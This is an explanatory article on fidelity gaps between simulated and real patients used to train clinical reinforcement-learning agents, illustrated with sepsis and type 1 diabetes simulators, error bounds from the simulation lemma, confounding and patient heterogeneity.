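# Fidelity gaps between simulated and real patients in training clinical decision-making agents

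## Simulated patients and the agents trained on them

A simulated patient stands in for a person receiving care. Nursing schools have long taught with simulated patients, both mannequins and software. Computer scientists now use the software kind to train agents, which are programs that learn through practice to choose better actions. The software takes the patient's condition and an action, such as a dose of a drug or a question about symptoms, and returns what happens next. A fidelity gap is any mismatch between such a simulator and the real setting it represents. An agent trained on a faulty simulated patient can learn the simulator's errors, which may then affect the advice the agent gives.

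### A sepsis patient, every four hours

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues. Septic shock, the most severe form, has a hospital mortality above 40%, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Intravenous fluids alone no longer maintain blood pressure in these patients, so clinicians add vasopressors, which raise it by narrowing the blood vessels. Both treatments can cause harm. For example, a large volume of fluid may restore blood pressure but leave the patient with fluid in the lungs or failing kidneys.

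Researchers at Imperial College London built an agent, the AI Clinician, to look for a better balance between fluids and vasopressors. It suggests a dose of each for every four-hour block of a stay in intensive care, and its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Critics proposed a faster loop that would respond to each drop in blood pressure. The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that such a loop would only automate existing guidelines. They said decades of research had not settled how much fluid a given patient needs, who needs vasopressors or when to start them.

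The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a sequence of decisions from their results. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) explains the method's terms with the same treatment problem. For a patient whose blood pressure is low and falling at eight in the morning, the *state* is the summary of the patient used to make the decision, here 47 features such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. The *action* is the pair of doses for the next four hours. The paper divides each treatment into five levels, zero plus the four quartiles of what physicians had prescribed, which makes 25 possible actions.

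By noon the patient is in a new state, and this change of state is called a *transition*. Transitions are uncertain, so a simulator has to supply a probability for each possible next state, written $p(s' \mid s, a)$. The *reward* is a number that measures how well things went. It is zero at every step until the last, when it is positive if the patient survived and negative if the patient died. A *policy*, $\pi$, is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action, and its value is the average total reward from following it, $V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$. The *behaviour policy* is the unwritten rule followed by the clinicians whose decisions are in the records. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

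Researchers choose these definitions, and the learned policy can be very sensitive to them. In one exercise, Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters, used the cluster as the state and learned a policy. They then repeated the clustering four times from different random starting points. Although the data and algorithm were the same, the new policies chose the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. In another exercise, the agent could decide only whether to put a patient on a ventilator, and it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did. The excess disappeared once the agent could also choose fluids and vasopressors. It had apparently identified patients who needed more care and chosen ventilation because no other treatment was available.

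A reinforcement learning agent tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward, so it sometimes has to choose badly to find out which actions are bad. For a patient in shock, a bad choice may mean four hours without the drug that would have saved the kidneys. Feedback is also slow and hard to interpret. The outcome in the sepsis data is survival 90 days after admission, and a death after twenty decisions gives little indication of which one was at fault. In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, Nan Jiang (2025) adds a practical objection from his experience as a computer scientist. Getting an agent to train at all on a new problem can take many attempts even in a fast simulator, and in clinical trials a single round of data collection easily takes months.

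Developers can learn from hospital records without experimenting on anyone, but the records contain outcomes only for the doses clinicians gave. Treatment can involve up to twenty dosing decisions, and few recorded patients will have received the dose a new policy would choose at every one. Off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's results from data gathered under another policy, therefore has little relevant data when the new policy differs greatly from clinical practice. A simulator can generate an outcome for any dose, as many times as the agent needs.

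### Families of simulator

*Towards Effective Patient Simulators* (Liventsev, Härmä and Petković, 2021) does not count Synthea, a program that generates whole medical histories, as a simulator because users cannot test how a patient would have fared under a different treatment. Programs that do accept an action and return its consequence differ mainly in what they use to determine the patient's next state.

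Some simulators model physiology with differential equations, which describe, for example, how fast a drug leaves the blood or how a tumour shrinks under chemotherapy. The user supplies starting values, a dosing schedule and the parameters of the patient's body, and the program returns the course of each modelled quantity over time. The UVA/Padova simulator does this for type 1 diabetes, and the Pulse Physiology Engine does it for circulation and breathing. In *DTR-Bench*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2024) assembled four such simulators, for chemotherapy, radiotherapy, diabetes and sepsis. They object that these models usually give every patient the same parameters and pass the agent clean, complete measurements, so an agent may memorise a pattern that scores well without learning anything about treatment. Their own versions add variation between patients, noise and missing values. Unlike data-driven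 simulators, equations can predict the response to a dose that no one has ever given, and the prediction will be right if the modelled mechanism is right.

Some simulated patients are tables of probabilities estimated from patient records. Their makers sort recorded moments of care into several hundred groups with similar measurements, treat each group as a state, and count how often each action led from one state to another. If clinicians chose a certain action in state A 200 times, and the patient was in state B four hours later in 30 of those cases, the table gives that transition a probability of 0.15. Given a state and an action, the simulator draws the next state at random using these probabilities. ICU-Sepsis (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) is a public example with 716 states and 25 actions.

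A simulated patient can be a neural network trained on medical records, which can take in a patient's whole history. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) fitted one to 20,092 intensive-care stays with sepsis. Its input is the record so far, in four-hour steps of 42 variables plus the doses already given, and a candidate dose. It predicts values for the next step and, from a 48-hour stretch of care, the probability of death within 90 days. The agent, a language model called SepsisAgent, proposes several doses, looks at the simulated response to each and then commits to one. In the last stage of its training, it treats simulated patients from start to finish. It earns reward for survival and for improvement in organ function and lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation), and loses reward for breaking treatment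 guidelines.

The network computes a distribution of possible next states but passes only the mean to the agent, so the same dose at the same point in the same history always produces the same, average response. In *Medical world models*, a review of such networks, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a useful simulator should keep the possible next states distinct, since the same apparent state can lead to quite different courses. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) presents a network of the same general type. Running that network with a different action shows how the learned model responds, but the paper warns against reading the result as an estimate of what the treatment causes.

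Some testbeds are built from trials of health apps in which the app repeatedly decides at random whether to send each participant a prompt. Researchers then fit a model to what people did next. Trials of HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks, have supplied data for such testbeds. The model takes the person's situation, such as the time of day and recent activity, and whether the app sent a prompt, and predicts what the person does next, such as the number of steps in the following half hour. Because the prompts were randomised, these data avoid a distortion common in hospital records, where the sickest patients get the most treatment and also die most often.

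To simulate a patient that an agent can talk to, a researcher gives a language model a written case, with an illness, a history and perhaps a temperament, and instructs it to answer as that person would. At each turn, the model receives the agent's question and the conversation so far, and writes a reply. ResidencyRL trains agents on patients of this kind. The transition consists of whatever the model writes next, so there is no equation or table of probabilities to inspect.

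### Testing an algorithm and producing a treatment policy

How accurate a simulator has to be depends on what its users want from it. When Jiang suggested building a simulator for a project on wireless networks, his collaborator objected that modelling the reflections of radio beams would be a research project in itself. The collaborator had in mind what Jiang calls a "digital twin", a close replica in which an agent learns the policy that will later run on the real system. Jiang wanted only a "vibe simulator", an easily built sandbox for testing whether the whole procedure works, from data collection through the learning algorithm to the final evaluation, after which the learned policy can be discarded.

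If a hospital will supply only past records, a developer using the sandbox has to restrict the agent to records of simulated clinicians treating simulated patients, even though the software would let it experiment freely. Digital twins, by contrast, are attractive because they allow free experiment. Success in the sandbox proves little, and Jiang claims only that it can rule out procedures that had no chance of working.

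Liventsev and colleagues had made nearly the same distinction four years earlier, between simulators that serve as patient models and simulators that serve as benchmarks for comparing algorithms. One of their benchmarks, HeartPole, simulates a creative professional who chooses every half hour between work, coffee, beer and sleep, with small rewards for productivity and a very large penalty for a heart attack. It is far too crude to use for medical advice, but its rules are so few that a developer can trace exactly why an algorithm failed.

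Simulator errors matter when a policy is meant for patients, because training pushes an agent towards whatever scores best in the simulator, and an error that makes a treatment look better than it is raises the score just as a real benefit would. Liventsev and colleagues describe this problem in GYMIC, an earlier neural-network simulator of sepsis. Some treatments appeared only a few times in its training data and happened to end well each time. In the simulator they became guaranteed cures, although they would be risky and possibly very harmful in a real patient.

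SepsisAgent learns its policy by practising on simulated patients, as one would with a digital twin, but the evidence for its simulator's accuracy is modest. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the network assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 80% of the time. That figure comes from patients whom clinicians treated in their usual way. Wu and colleagues state that their models are not intended for real clinical decisions, and Choudhary and colleagues likewise rule out using ICU-Sepsis to guide medical practice. Such results are best read as evidence about training methods, and much less as evidence about how to treat sepsis.

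### Why a patient is harder to simulate than a robot

Jiang's standard example of a digital twin comes from robotics, and he names human biology and psychology among the things that are hard to simulate accurately. Robot simulators have errors too. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) lists friction, air resistance and sensor delays among the details they tend to leave out. A common remedy is to vary the physics during training, so that the real world is just another variation to the agent. A team at OpenAI trained a robotic hand this way, randomly varying the sizes, masses and friction coefficients of the objects it held, and the skill carried over to the physical hand. Engineers in this position know which quantities are uncertain and roughly how much each can vary, and they can test their guesses on the real hand as often as they like.

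In people, much of the relevant variation is unidentified and has no known range. Two patients with the same age, blood pressure and lactate may respond differently to the same dose for reasons that nobody measured, and the difference may last throughout their treatment.

People also react to advice, unlike the objects a robot handles. A patient may skip tablets, silence an app that prompts too often or withhold information from a doctor, and a clinician may overrule the agent. Liu, Li and colleagues include patients' adherence and clinicians' behaviour among the reasons two people who appear to be in the same state can follow different courses. A simulator that omits these reactions assumes that patients always follow advice.

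A robot's sensors report on a fixed schedule, but in a hospital a clinician has to order a lactate test, often because something about the patient looks worrying. The presence of a result therefore carries information about the clinician's judgement. According to the same review, the sequence of events in a hospital record reflects coding practice, access to care and the intensity of monitoring as well as the progress of the disease. A network trained to predict how such records continue therefore learns both the hospital's practices and the course of the illness.

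Within medicine, too, simulators for guiding a catheter or an ultrasound probe come closer to a working loop of prediction and action than simulators of disease do. According to the review, this is because the action is a movement whose result soon appears on the screen. The effects of a drug may take days to show, and some are never recorded. Clinicians also can't return a sepsis patient to an earlier state to try a different dose, as a robotics laboratory can reset an arm to try a different grip.

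## What it means for a simulator to be faithful

A developer who trains a policy on simulated patients ends up with a score, such as the share of simulated patients who survive. A hospital needs to know what the same policy would score with real patients, and the difference between the two scores is the performance gap. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, write it for a policy $\pi$ as

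$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi),$$

where $\psi_s$ is the score in the simulator and $\psi_r$ is the score on the same measure in the real setting. If 80% of simulated patients survive under a policy and 72% of real patients would, the gap is 8 percentage points. A negative gap means that the policy does better in reality. In medicine $\psi_r$ is usually unknown, because measuring it means treating patients with an unproven policy.

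A simulator with a small gap can still be inaccurate, because its errors can cancel. For example, a simulator that understates the risk of fluids and overstates the risk of vasopressors may still give the right survival rate for a policy that uses both.

### Four sources of the gap

Liu, Chen and colleagues trace the gap to four parts of the decision problem: observation, action, transition and reward. Their examples are robots and language models that operate software tools, but each source of the gap has a counterpart in sepsis treatment.

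An observation gap arises when the agent receives information in the simulator that it would not have at the bedside. A simulated patient may supply a lactate value at every four-hour step, while a real result is available only if someone orders the test, and it may be hours old by the time the agent uses it.

An action gap arises when the same instruction leads to different treatment in the simulator and in a real hospital. An agent trained on the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor learns to choose a range of doses, but a nurse has to set the pump to one rate, and the lowest and highest doses in the range may affect a patient differently. The simulator may also deliver the drug immediately, while hospital staff need time to prepare it.

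A transition gap is an error in how the simulated patient changes. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026) compared the Pulse Physiology Engine with records of sepsis patients. Where they detected errors, Pulse consistently put sodium and glucose too high, and chloride and skin temperature too low. An agent that learned to control insulin on these simulated patients could learn to treat a rise in glucose that real patients do not have.

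A reward gap is a difference between what the agent is trained to maximise and what patients and clinicians want. If the reward depends only on survival at 90 days, a patient who survives but needs permanent dialysis counts as a complete success.

These sources of error overlap. A drug that arrives late changes the patient's course and therefore the reward. Lin and Sun (2025), in *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a transition error often comes from a variable missing from the state. A robot may have the same recorded state on snow and on dry ground but move differently. Similarly, two patients with identical charts may respond differently to fluid because one has a weak heart. A developer could classify that omission as an observation error or a transition error.

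No formula therefore divides $G$ into four separate shares. The scheme is more useful for testing, because a developer can change one part and hold the others fixed. Liu and colleagues cite a test of this kind on language models that call software tools. When the users' instructions changed from English to Chinese, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but entered Chinese words where the software required English ones.

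### Realism, prediction and interventional correctness

A simulator looks realistic if a clinician could not tell its output from a real chart, but this is a weak property. A program that ignored the agent's doses and replayed the chart of a random past patient would look realistic, yet the agent would learn nothing about treatment from it.

Predicting what happens under usual care is harder. Given a patient's record and the dose a clinician chose, the simulator has to predict the next measurements or the risk of death, and its predictions have to match how often those outcomes occur in real patients. Developers can check this against held-out records, and most published accuracy figures, including the one for SepsisAgent's network, come from such checks.

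An agent in training needs more than this, because it will try doses that clinicians would not have chosen for that patient. Cornish and colleagues call a simulator *interventionally correct* if it gives the right distribution of outcomes under every possible sequence of actions. Let $X_0$ stand for what is known about the patient at the start, and $a_{1:T}$ for a sequence of $T$ actions. Let $X_{1:T}(a_{1:T})$ stand for the measurements that would follow if the care team took those actions, and $\hat{X}_{1:T}(x_0, a_{1:T})$ for the simulator's output when it starts from $x_0$. The definition requires that

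$$\text{Law}\left[\hat{X}_{1:T}(x_0, a_{1:T})\right] = \text{Law}\left[X_{1:T}(a_{1:T}) \mid X_0 = x_0\right]$$

for every sequence of actions and, apart from a set of starting points with probability zero, every $x_0$. "Law" means the probability distribution. The quantities $X_{1:T}(a_{1:T})$ are potential outcomes. There is one for each sequence of actions, but a patient's record can show only the one for the treatment that patient received.

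The definition concerns frequencies, so a correct simulator must predict how many out of a hundred similar patients would die under a given treatment, but not which ones. Those frequencies are enough for planning, and Cornish and colleagues note that the definition also covers policies that choose each action based on earlier measurements. The simulator is guaranteed to be correct only for the population in the definition, and may be wrong at a hospital whose patients respond differently.

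A simulator can predict usual care perfectly and still fail this test. In an example from Cornish and colleagues, hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but makes a car with old pads skid. Drivers know how old their pads are and brake gently if the pads are old, but the data don't include the pads' age. A simulator that matches the data will therefore predict that braking hard stops the car.

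The same thing can happen with fluids in sepsis. Suppose half the patients have weak hearts, which clinicians notice at the bedside but do not record. They give a large volume of fluid to patients with strong hearts and a small volume to the rest. The survival rates below are invented for illustration.

| Treatment | Strong heart | Weak heart | True rate if everyone receives it | Rate in the records |
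|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large volume | 90% | 40% | 65% | 90% |
| Small volume | 80% | 60% | 70% | 60% |

A simulator fitted to these records predicts 90% survival with a large volume and 60% with a small one. Both predictions are right for new patients treated by the same clinicians, and so is the overall survival rate of 75%. An agent trained in the simulator will give everyone a large volume, with a predicted survival rate of 90%. The actual rate would be 65%, lower than under the clinicians and lower than if everyone had received a small volume. More records of the same kind would not remove this confounding, because the state of the heart would still affect both the treatment and the outcome.

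An interventionally correct simulator would look worse in this comparison, because it would give 65% survival for a large volume while the records show 90%. The two standards agree when no unrecorded factor influences the choice of treatment, as in a randomized trial. This is rarely certain with hospital records, so Cornish and colleagues use them to look for a simulator's errors rather than to certify that it is correct.

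### How small errors add up

Even without confounding, a simulator will get each step slightly wrong. The usual measure of this error is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the total-variation error is 0.01 and a patient's simulated chance of kidney failure in the next four hours is 5%, the true chance is between 4% and 6%.

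*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write machine-learning programs, but it proves a general rule: after $H$ steps, the distributions of simulated and real states differ by at most $H\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any one step. Each step adds at most $\varepsilon$ of new error, and the error carried over from earlier steps cannot grow by passing through another step. If a patient's stay involves 20 decisions, each with an error of at most 0.01, and survival is the only outcome that counts, the simulator's estimate of survival can be wrong by up to 20 percentage points.

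The exact worst case is a little smaller. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the overlap between the two distributions, which shrinks by at most 1% per step here. After 20 steps, at least $0.99^{20} = 0.818$ of the overlap remains, so the survival estimate can be wrong by at most 18.2 points. A simulator would reach this limit if it omitted a complication that killed 1% of surviving patients in every four-hour block and nothing else killed them. All simulated patients would then live, compared with 81.8% of real ones. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, so the total error is often smaller.

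These are special cases of the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh first proved in 2002. It compares the score of one policy in two decision problems that have the same states and actions but slightly different transitions and rewards. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. Suppose that in every state the expected reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon_R$, and the probabilities of the possible next states are wrong by at most $\epsilon_T$ when one adds up the absolute differences. ($\epsilon_T$ is twice the total-variation error.) Then, for every policy and starting state,

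$$\left|V^{\pi} - \hat{V}^{\pi}\right| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of future steps that matter, and it is also the highest possible score. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the transition error grows with the square of this number, so it matters much more than the reward error. A longer horizon gives the simulator more opportunities to move the patient to the wrong state, and each such mistake affects the reward at every later step. In the survival example, only the last step earns a reward, so the error grows with the number of steps rather than its square.

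With a long horizon this bound soon becomes useless. Take $\gamma = 0.99$, correct rewards and a total-variation error of 0.01. The highest possible score is 100, and the lemma promises only that the estimate is within 99 of the truth. If the error doubles, the bound rises to 198, which is more than any two scores can differ. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual proof keeps adding the full error at each step, even after the two distributions have nothing left in common. Their corrected bound is

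$$\left|V^{\pi} - \hat{V}^{\pi}\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)},$$

which gives about 50 in the first case. No smaller bound is possible under the same assumptions, because they construct a pair of decision problems that differ by exactly this much.

The assumptions are also hard to meet in medicine. The error limit has to hold for every state and action, including a dose that only three patients ever received. Total variation can also be too strict a measure. SepsisAgent's network outputs only the average next state, and a single value has a total-variation distance of 1 from any continuous distribution, however accurate the average. The lemma then guarantees nothing, although the simulator might still be useful. A more serious problem is that developers usually estimate the error from records of usual care, while the lemma requires the error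 under the policy's own actions. In the fluid example, the error estimated from usual care is zero, but the error for a large volume is 25 points.

Testing one step at a time also misses the problem that, after the first step, a simulator works from states it has produced itself, which may not resemble any in the records. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) describes a training method that starts the model from its own predicted states and compares its next prediction with what happened in the real environment. When outcomes are deterministic, the resulting measure gives a tighter bound than ordinary one-step error, but this advantage does not hold in general when outcomes are random, as they are for patients.

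### Why fidelity depends on the policy

A simulator can be much more accurate for some policies than for others, so a single accuracy figure can mislead. In the fluid example, the simulator overestimates the policy that gives everyone a large volume by 25 points (90% in the simulator, 65% in reality) and underestimates the policy that gives everyone a small volume by 10 points. The *Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma that accounts for this dependence on the policy. It replaces the worst error in any state with the average error over the data, but adds a term for how far the policy under evaluation departs from the behaviour policy. A simulator fitted to hospital records may therefore be adequate for a policy that adjusts usual care slightly but useless for one that replaces it.

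Choosing the policy that scores best in the simulator creates a further bias. Suppose that ten policies would all give 70% survival in reality, and that the simulator's errors are independent across policies and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. Each policy's score is then unbiased, but the highest of the ten is inflated on average because it belongs to the policy with the most favourable error. The expected maximum of ten independent standard normal variables is about 1.54, so the winner's simulated survival is 74.6% on average, about 4.6 points too high.

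With 100 policies the expected excess is 7.5 points, and with 1,000 it is 9.7. Running more simulated patients through the same simulator would not remove this excess, because the error comes from the simulator's rules, not from a small sample. A second simulator with errors independent of the first's would give the winning policy an unbiased score.

In this example the hospital loses nothing by picking the winner, since all ten policies are equally good. When policies do differ, the same formula from Lee and colleagues shows how much of the apparent improvement is real. Suppose the policies' true survival rates are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the simulator's errors are as before. The winner will appear to be about 5.5 points better than the average policy but will really be about 1.7 points better, with simulator error accounting for the rest.

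Training searches far more than ten policies. In a simulator the size of ICU-Sepsis, with 25 actions and 716 states, there are more than $10^{1000}$ possible policies that pick one action in each state. One cannot simply put that number into the formula, because two policies that differ in a single state share almost all their errors. Training also moves step by step towards whatever raises the score, rather than drawing policies at random, and this can lead an agent to errors like GYMIC's guaranteed cures. An agent that finds such an error will use it in every simulated patient, and more training will make it do so more reliably. Lin and Sun similarly observe that robotics methods that learn a model of the environment often overfit to features peculiar to the simulator.

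### Ranking policies with a wrong simulator

A developer who wants only the best of several policies might reply that the absolute scores do not matter, provided that the simulator puts the policies in the right order. For two policies $A$ and $B$, the definition of the performance gap gives

$$\psi_s(A) - \psi_s(B) = \left[\psi_r(A) - \psi_r(B)\right] + \left[G(A) - G(B)\right].$$

An error that shifts both policies' scores equally does not change their order. If simulated patients are all somewhat too healthy and every policy gains 10 points as a result, the order is still correct. More generally, if $A$ is truly better, the simulator ranks it first exactly when $G(B) - G(A)$ is smaller than $A$'s true advantage.

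The individual gaps are rarely known, but a limit on their size also limits how much worse the chosen option can be than the best one. Lee and colleagues show that if every score is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the top-scoring option is the best one whenever the true gap between the best and second-best options exceeds $2\varepsilon$. When that gap is smaller, the choice may be wrong, but the chosen option is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best. Lobel and Parr derive the same factor of two for a policy optimized in an inaccurate model, because the simulator may underestimate the value of the best policy by $\varepsilon$ and overestimate the value of the selected one by $\varepsilon$.

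With errors of up to 3 points, the guarantee requires the best policy to save at least 6 more patients in every 100 than the next-best policy, or slightly more to rule out a tie. With the 18.2-point error from the 20-step example, the required difference is over 36 points, which is implausibly large for a choice between two ways of dosing fluids. A simulator can still rank policies correctly when the difference is smaller, but the developer then needs some other reason to believe its errors are similar for all the policies.

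That belief is least safe when the errors depend on the treatment. In the fluid example, a small volume is actually better by 5 points, but the two policies' gaps differ by 35 points, so the simulator puts a large volume ahead by 30. For ranking policies, a simulator that is slightly wrong about every patient's starting health is therefore much less dangerous than one that is wrong about a single drug.

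A model that fits the data closely overall can still rank treatments in the wrong order. Lee and colleagues prove this with an artificial example, restated here in medical terms. Patients survive 80% of the time under treatment A and 30% under treatment B. The record also contains ten yes-or-no entries that have no bearing on survival, and each is "yes" for 10% of patients on A and 90% of patients on B. Suppose a simple model must use one probability per treatment for all eleven items. The best fit is then about 0.16 for A and 0.85 for B, because the ten irrelevant entries outweigh survival. An agent that relies on this model would always choose B, the worse treatment. A more flexible model could fit each entry separately and avoid the mistake, so the result applies to models too simple for their data. But hospital records contain many more measurements than deaths, and a network that must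 predict all of them may use little of its capacity to predict survival.

Lee and colleagues recommend training a model to predict directly which option will do better, without simulating what happens in between. Their model picked the better of two programs 79.4% of the time, after training on 5,000 pairs in which both programs had been run. Medicine has little data like this, because a patient cannot receive both treatments from the same starting point. A randomised trial can compare the average results of two treatments, but it does not show which would have been better for a particular patient.

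A correct ranking also doesn't show whether a hospital should replace its present practice. Suppose a simulator adds 10 points to every policy's survival rate and the best policy scores 78%. That policy's true survival rate is 68%, so a hospital whose clinicians achieve 72% would do harm by adopting it. Comparing the policy with an imitation of usual care scored in the same simulator removes any error the two scores share. This comparison would not have helped in the fluid example, where the imitation's score of 75% is accurate but the policy that gives everyone a large volume scores 90%.

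## Differences between patients

In the fluid example, the simulator was wrong because clinicians gave large volumes only to patients with strong hearts. Choosing the treatment at random would remove that confounding. A simulator fitted to the randomised data would correctly predict that small volumes are better on average, so an agent would give them to everyone. 70% of patients would then survive, compared with 75% if each patient received the volume that suited their heart.

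Heterogeneity means lasting differences between people in how they progress, respond or behave. It doesn't include variation within one person, such as blood pressure that may rise by 8 points after one dose and by 3 after the same dose the next day. Recorded features explain some lasting differences. For example, if heavier patients need more of a drug, a simulator can account for this by including weight in its state. Problems arise when lasting differences are not recorded.

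### A hidden parameter

A hidden parameter, $\xi$, in the transition rule can represent a difference between patients, so that $p(s' \mid s, a)$ becomes $p(s' \mid s, a, \xi)$. Unlike the state $s$, which changes from step to step, $\xi$ stays the same throughout a patient's care. It may stand for one quantity, such as how strongly the blood vessels respond to vasopressors, or for many. Any randomness that remains once $s$, $a$ and $\xi$ are fixed is variation within the patient.

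A simulator without $\xi$ learns an average over the patients in its records:

$$\bar{p}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{\xi} p(\xi \mid s, a)\, p(s' \mid s, a, \xi),$$

where $p(\xi \mid s, a)$ is the share of each type of patient among those who were in state $s$ and received action $a$. Drawing from this average at every step amounts to giving the patient a new type every four hours. Take a drug that always works in half of patients and never works in the rest. In the pooled records a dose works 50% of the time, so in the simulator each dose is a coin toss, and only about 3% of patients fail to respond to five doses in a row. The true figure is 50%. An agent trained there has no reason to stop a drug that has failed four times, because the fifth dose looks as promising as the first. A network that reads the patient's whole history can in principle avoid this mistake, since earlier responses carry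 information about $\xi$.

### Two types of patient

Averaging can do harm even when there is only one decision. Suppose a high dose of some drug raises survival from 70% to 90% in half of patients (type A) and lowers it from 70% to 55% in the other half (type B).

| Policy | Type A | Type B | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose for everyone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| High dose for everyone | 90% | 55% | 72.5% |
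| High dose for type A only | 90% | 70% | 80% |

A simulator of the average patient shows 72.5% survival on the high dose and 70% on the usual one, so the agent gives everyone the high dose. This lowers the chance of survival by 15 percentage points for half the patients. The harm does not show up in the scores, because 72.5% of real patients would also survive, making the performance gap zero. For this one decision, the simulator is also interventionally correct, because it gives the right survival rate for each dose.

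Keeping the two types apart in the simulator raises survival only if the agent can find out who belongs to which. If nothing distinguishes them beforehand, the high dose for everyone still gives the highest survival, although developers would at least see whom it harms. But suppose that an early sign, such as the change in lactate after a small trial dose, identifies either type correctly with probability $q$. If the agent gives the high dose only to patients who appear to be type A, survival in per cent is

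$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[90q + 70(1-q)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[70q + 55(1-q)\right] = 62.5 + 17.5q.$$

This gives higher survival than giving everyone the high dose when $q$ exceeds about 0.57, so even a weak sign is worth using. With $q = 0.8$, survival is 76.5%.

If each simulated patient stays the same type throughout, an agent could learn by trial and error to look for the sign. It would earn more reward by giving a small dose, waiting and then deciding than by giving everyone the high dose at once, provided that the small dose and the wait did little harm. In the averaged simulator, the response to the small dose is unrelated to what happens next, so the agent would gain nothing by waiting.

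### The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator

The UVA/Padova simulator, from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova, represents patients as distinct individuals. People with type 1 diabetes make too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and have to take it as a treatment. An artificial pancreas delivers it using a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that sets the dose. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, a dangerous fall in glucose, and the dose that causes it varies widely between people. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) argued that most diabetes simulators of the time could predict only the average result of a trial, whereas a dosing algorithm has to work for a particular person.

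The simulator follows glucose and insulin through the body with a set of differential equations. In the 2008 version, for example, the liver releases glucose at the rate

$$\text{EGP}(t) = k_{p1} - k_{p2}\,G_p(t) - k_{p3}\,X_L(t),$$

where $G_p$ is the amount of glucose in the blood plasma and $X_L$ is a delayed insulin signal. All virtual patients share this equation, but each has different values of the three constants. A patient with a large $k_{p3}$ has a liver that cuts its output sharply when insulin arrives. The full list of constants, 26 of them free to vary, plays the part of $\xi$. Insulin's effect on glucose uptake differs more than sevenfold among the virtual adults.

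The developers created each virtual patient by drawing its list of constants at random from a joint distribution, which describes how much each constant varies and which ones tend to be high or low together. They drew 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) explains that reliable distributions were at first available only for adults without diabetes. The developers assumed that people with the disease differ from one another as much as people without it do, and shifted the averages, for instance by raising the liver's resting output of glucose. They shifted the averages again for the young, making children more sensitive to insulin and adolescents less so. The spread between patients was therefore largely an assumption, although the review *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* describes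 the cohort as a sample from distributions for type 1 diabetes.

In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in testing artificial-pancreas algorithms before human trials. In April it allowed a clinical trial based only on simulated tests. Kovatchev and colleagues argue that hundreds of varied virtual patients represent differences between people better than a small group of animals does, and let developers test an algorithm under extreme conditions. They had checked the virtual patients against data from people with the disease. The virtual patients reproduced how much a unit of insulin lowers glucose in different people, glucose traces from children in a clinical trial, and traces from adults in whom researchers had induced moderate hypoglycaemia.

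The developers still regarded clinical trials as necessary and did not claim that good results in the simulator guarantee good results in patients. The simulator was meant to expose bad algorithms before a supervised trial, which is less demanding than producing a policy for unsupervised use.

*The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* (Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues, 2014) reports that hypoglycaemia was much more frequent in later trials of automated insulin delivery than in the earlier version of the simulator. In the revised 2013 version, insulin acts more strongly as glucose falls below its resting level, and the body releases glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose again. The glucagon response fades over years of disease, so the developers also gave each virtual patient a plausible age at onset. In the paper's comparison, this version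 matched the glucose traces from a trial.

A simulated cohort can match a real one in total glucose variance and still misrepresent individual patients. The total is the variance between people plus the variance within them, and many combinations give the same total. If most of the variance is between people, a clinician can tune an algorithm to each patient once, but if most of it is within people, the tuned dose will soon be wrong.

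Early versions of the simulator kept each patient's parameters fixed over time. According to the review *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Dalla Man and colleagues acknowledge that simulations of several meals would therefore be unrealistic, and that the FDA had accepted the simulator only for single meals.

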